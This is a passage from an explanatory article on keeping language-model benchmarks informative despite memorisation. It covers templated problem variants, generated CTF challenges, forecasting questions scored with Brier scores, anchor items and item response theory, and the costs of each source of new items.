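In one version, p = 0.6, a = 10, q = 0.5 and T = 60, so the call costs 6 + 25 = $31. Changing the values to p = 0.8, a = 15, q = 0.6 and T = 45 gives 12 + 18 = $30, and a model that has only memorised "31" will get the new version wrong. The template also needs conditions, such as T > a.

A template can also change the structure of a problem. In one problem, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. Without the second price, the call costs $36. If the price instead falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills above $10 reduces that to $18. Accuracy fell as Mirzadeh and colleagues added such clauses, but this is not a sign of memorisation, since longer problems are harder for people too.

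Cheng and colleagues describe other generators that work in similar ways. "Functionalisation", which researchers have applied to the MATH benchmark, turns each question and answer into a short program that can produce any number of variants. DyVal builds problems from graphs of connected steps, so an evaluator can control how many steps a solution needs.

### Do lower scores on variants show memorisation?

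Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 benchmark questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, and 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. They suggest contamination as one explanation. The drop on the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B and larger for models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.

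They were also struck by how much a model's score varied between the 50 tests. The gap between the best and worst scores was over 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, but chance would produce gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any question, its scores on 100-question tests have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Even if it always solves 60 of the templates and solves the other 40 half the time, the gap will be about 14 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the GSM-Symbolic study as its main example of why such results need proper statistical analysis.

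The agreement among 21 models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than the generated versions, nearly every model would score higher on them without having memorised anything.

Changing only the names in the problems left scores much closer to the originals than changing the numbers did. Memorisation could explain this, since a remembered answer is still correct when Anna becomes Maria but not when 10 minutes becomes 15. The models might also make more mistakes when the numbers are less convenient. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the numbers in similar ranges, and report that the models could still do the arithmetic in those ranges. GSM1k's newly written problems are better evidence of memorisation because people had compared their difficulty with that of the originals.

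The study's largest drops in accuracy came from adding an irrelevant detail. In one problem, a boy picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65% on problems like this. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test with leading models of 2026 and found that the effect shrank drastically once problems in which the added detail might reasonably matter were removed. Some of the apparent errors were therefore sensible readings of ambiguous questions.

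### A model can learn the template

If a developer trains a model on thousands of versions of the phone-call problem, the model can learn the formula and solve every future version. A high score on 100 such templates would then be weak evidence that the model can do other school mathematics. Replacing LAVA's injected bugs every month had the same weakness, because the new bugs kept the old pattern.

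Mirzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that a few solved examples may be enough to help some models answer an altered question. They gave models eight solved versions of a question before asking another version with an irrelevant detail. The examples barely helped some models but greatly helped others that had been weaker on the ordinary questions.

*Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, describes PicoCTF 2014, a hacking contest in which 3,185 eligible teams of school students took part. For some challenges, the organisers generated many versions so that two teams rarely received the same one. In a simple cipher challenge, the server added a random flag, the hidden string that players must find, to a fixed message and then shifted every letter the same random number of places along the alphabet.

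When versions of a challenge have different flags, a team that submits another version's flag has probably copied it. Burket and colleagues found that 0.8% of the flags submitted for generated challenges were copies and that 14% of teams had submitted at least one. Teams can still share the method, however, and a language model that learns the method from a write-up of one version may be able to solve every version.

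Generated items also need more testing than fixed ones. A second cipher used a random key between 0 and 255, and one of its 100 versions received the key 0, which left the message unencrypted. In another challenge, the grading program wrongly rejected about one flag in thirteen because it removed a final "t" or "d". The organisers had tried several versions beforehand without noticing.

Burket and colleagues found it easier to generate challenges for beginners, who need to practise standard attacks. Advanced challenges usually depend on an unfamiliar trick, and the trick becomes familiar once a generator reuses it. Templates are therefore least useful for testing whether a model can discover something new.

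### Questions without an answer yet

Nobody can memorise whether a central bank will cut interest rates next quarter. Evaluators can ask a model for the probability of such an event, wait for the outcome, and calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

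The first drawback is delay. If the questions take three months to settle, the model is at least three months old when it is scored, and its developer may already have replaced it. An evaluator could avoid this by asking about events between the model's cutoff and today, but the test would then depend on the cutoff being accurate, and a model with web access could look up the outcome.

The second drawback is that a good forecaster can score badly by chance. Suppose every event in a test has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 70% will average a Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22, which is worse. On a single question, the worse forecaster still does better whenever the event fails to happen, which is 30% of the time. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Questions about the same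 election or war are not independent, so a real test may need many more.

An agent that searches the web can also copy other people's forecasts, such as those on a betting market. The agent may then score very well without showing that it can forecast anything itself. Evaluators can check for this by comparing its forecasts with the public ones available at the time.

Unsolved research problems also have no published answer, and *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that more mathematics benchmarks now include them. As with unknown bugs, a success that someone can check is much stronger evidence than a failure, because nobody knows how difficult the problem is or whether it has a solution.

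### Putting scores from different tests on one scale

GPT-5.5, the best model in *Beyond Benchmarks*, correctly answered 74% of the ArXivMath questions from January to April 2026. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 91% for Claude Opus 5 on the 49 questions from June. The newer model may be better, or June's questions may have been easier, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

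The simplest solution is to run the older model on the new questions. If GPT-5.5 also scored 91% on the June set, the difference between the two original scores would be no evidence that Claude Opus 5 was better. This works only if the older model is still available and the evaluator keeps the test conditions the same. When the MathArena team raised the limit on tool calls from 20 to 200 per problem, DeepSeek-V3.2's score on one set of problems rose from 25% to 50%.

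If the older model is no longer available, evaluators can put some of the same items, called *anchor items*, in both tests. Suppose they tested model A in January and model B in June. Each test had 40 anchor items and a larger number of new items.

| Model | Anchor items | January's new items | June's new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | (43%) |
| B | 75% | (82%) | 60% |

June's new items were probably harder, because B scored lower than A on new items (60% against 70%) but higher on the anchors.

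*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, supplies the estimates. In the version that *Beyond Benchmarks* uses, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is the item's difficulty, and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1 for every item and the items within each group are equally difficult, the calculation needs only odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. On the anchors, A's odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and B's are 75/25 = 3, so B's odds are twice A's. The formula implies that they are twice as high on every other item too. A's odds on January's new items are 70/30 = 2.33, so B's would be 4.67, or 82%. B's odds on June's new items are 1.5, so A's would be 0.75, or 43%.

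Forty anchors are too few for a reliable result. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of their odds runs from about 0.8 to 5, so A could be slightly better. With 400 anchors and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 1.5 to 2.7.

The method also fails if the anchors become known. Suppose B is no better than A but has memorised 15 of the 40 anchors. It answers those 15 correctly and 60% of the other 25, for a score of 30 out of 40, or 75%. The calculation would then wrongly show that B is the stronger model and that June's items are hard. Evaluators can keep the anchors private, but they must still show them to every model they test. They can also retire old anchors and use some of each month's new items as anchors for the following month. The errors from each step then accumulate, and after 12 equally uncertain steps the standard error is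 about 3.5 times as large as after one.

MathArena's comparison of AIME 2024 and 2025 linked the two tests through human results instead of shared items. This works if similar people enter each year and the problems that are harder for people are also harder for models. The second condition doesn't always hold. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models do worse on some picture puzzles for younger pupils than on the AIME problems.

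The MathArena team uses item response theory to estimate how models would do on benchmarks they have not taken. The method links benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. The ranking hardly changed when the team assumed that α, which measures how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker models, was the same for every question. When they left out one family of benchmarks at a time, nine of the top ten models always stayed in the top ten, although one model moved by five places. This kind of analysis requires results for each question, not just total scores. Stanford AIMS's *MathArena*, a page in a database of test results, has these for 1,734 questions and 104 models or other test-takers.

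### Cost, realism and shelf life

| Source of new items | Main cost | Realism | How long items stay useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | Little, since organisers write the problems | Contest puzzles, not everyday work | Until newer models train on them |
| Software projects | Installing projects and checking tests | Real repairs, but some are badly described | Until newer models train on them |
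| Research papers | Expert review | Real results, reduced to short questions | Until newer models train on them; search can reveal answers immediately |
| Templates | Writing and testing each template | Usually narrow | Versions are disposable, but the template becomes familiar |
| Forecasts | Waiting for many outcomes | Real events | Until the outcome is known |

Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 running more than 50 models on seven contests, excluding development costs. By comparison, they report that Humanity's Last Exam used $500,000 in prize money to attract questions. But only a few suitable contests take place each year, and most have 40 problems or fewer. If a model scores 70% on 30 problems, the margin of error for its accuracy on similar problems is about ±16 percentage points.

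Research papers provide far more material, but it needs checking. For ArXivMath, a language model drafts about 200 questions a month, and about 30 pass the automatic filters and human review. Faults are especially common among questions that no model can solve. The MathArena team collected 24 contest problems that four leading models had failed to solve, and further checks showed that half were faulty.

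New items can also become too easy before anyone memorises them. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best average score across MathArena rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later, and that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. Such contests can still separate smaller models, but no longer the leading ones. The MathArena team has therefore added harder tasks, including ArXivLean, in which a model must write computer-checkable proofs of recent research results. GPT-5.5 solved 17% of these in spring 2026. Running an earlier model, GPT-5.4, on the first set of ArXivLean problems cost almost $10 per answer, so the team replaces the problems every three months instead of monthly.
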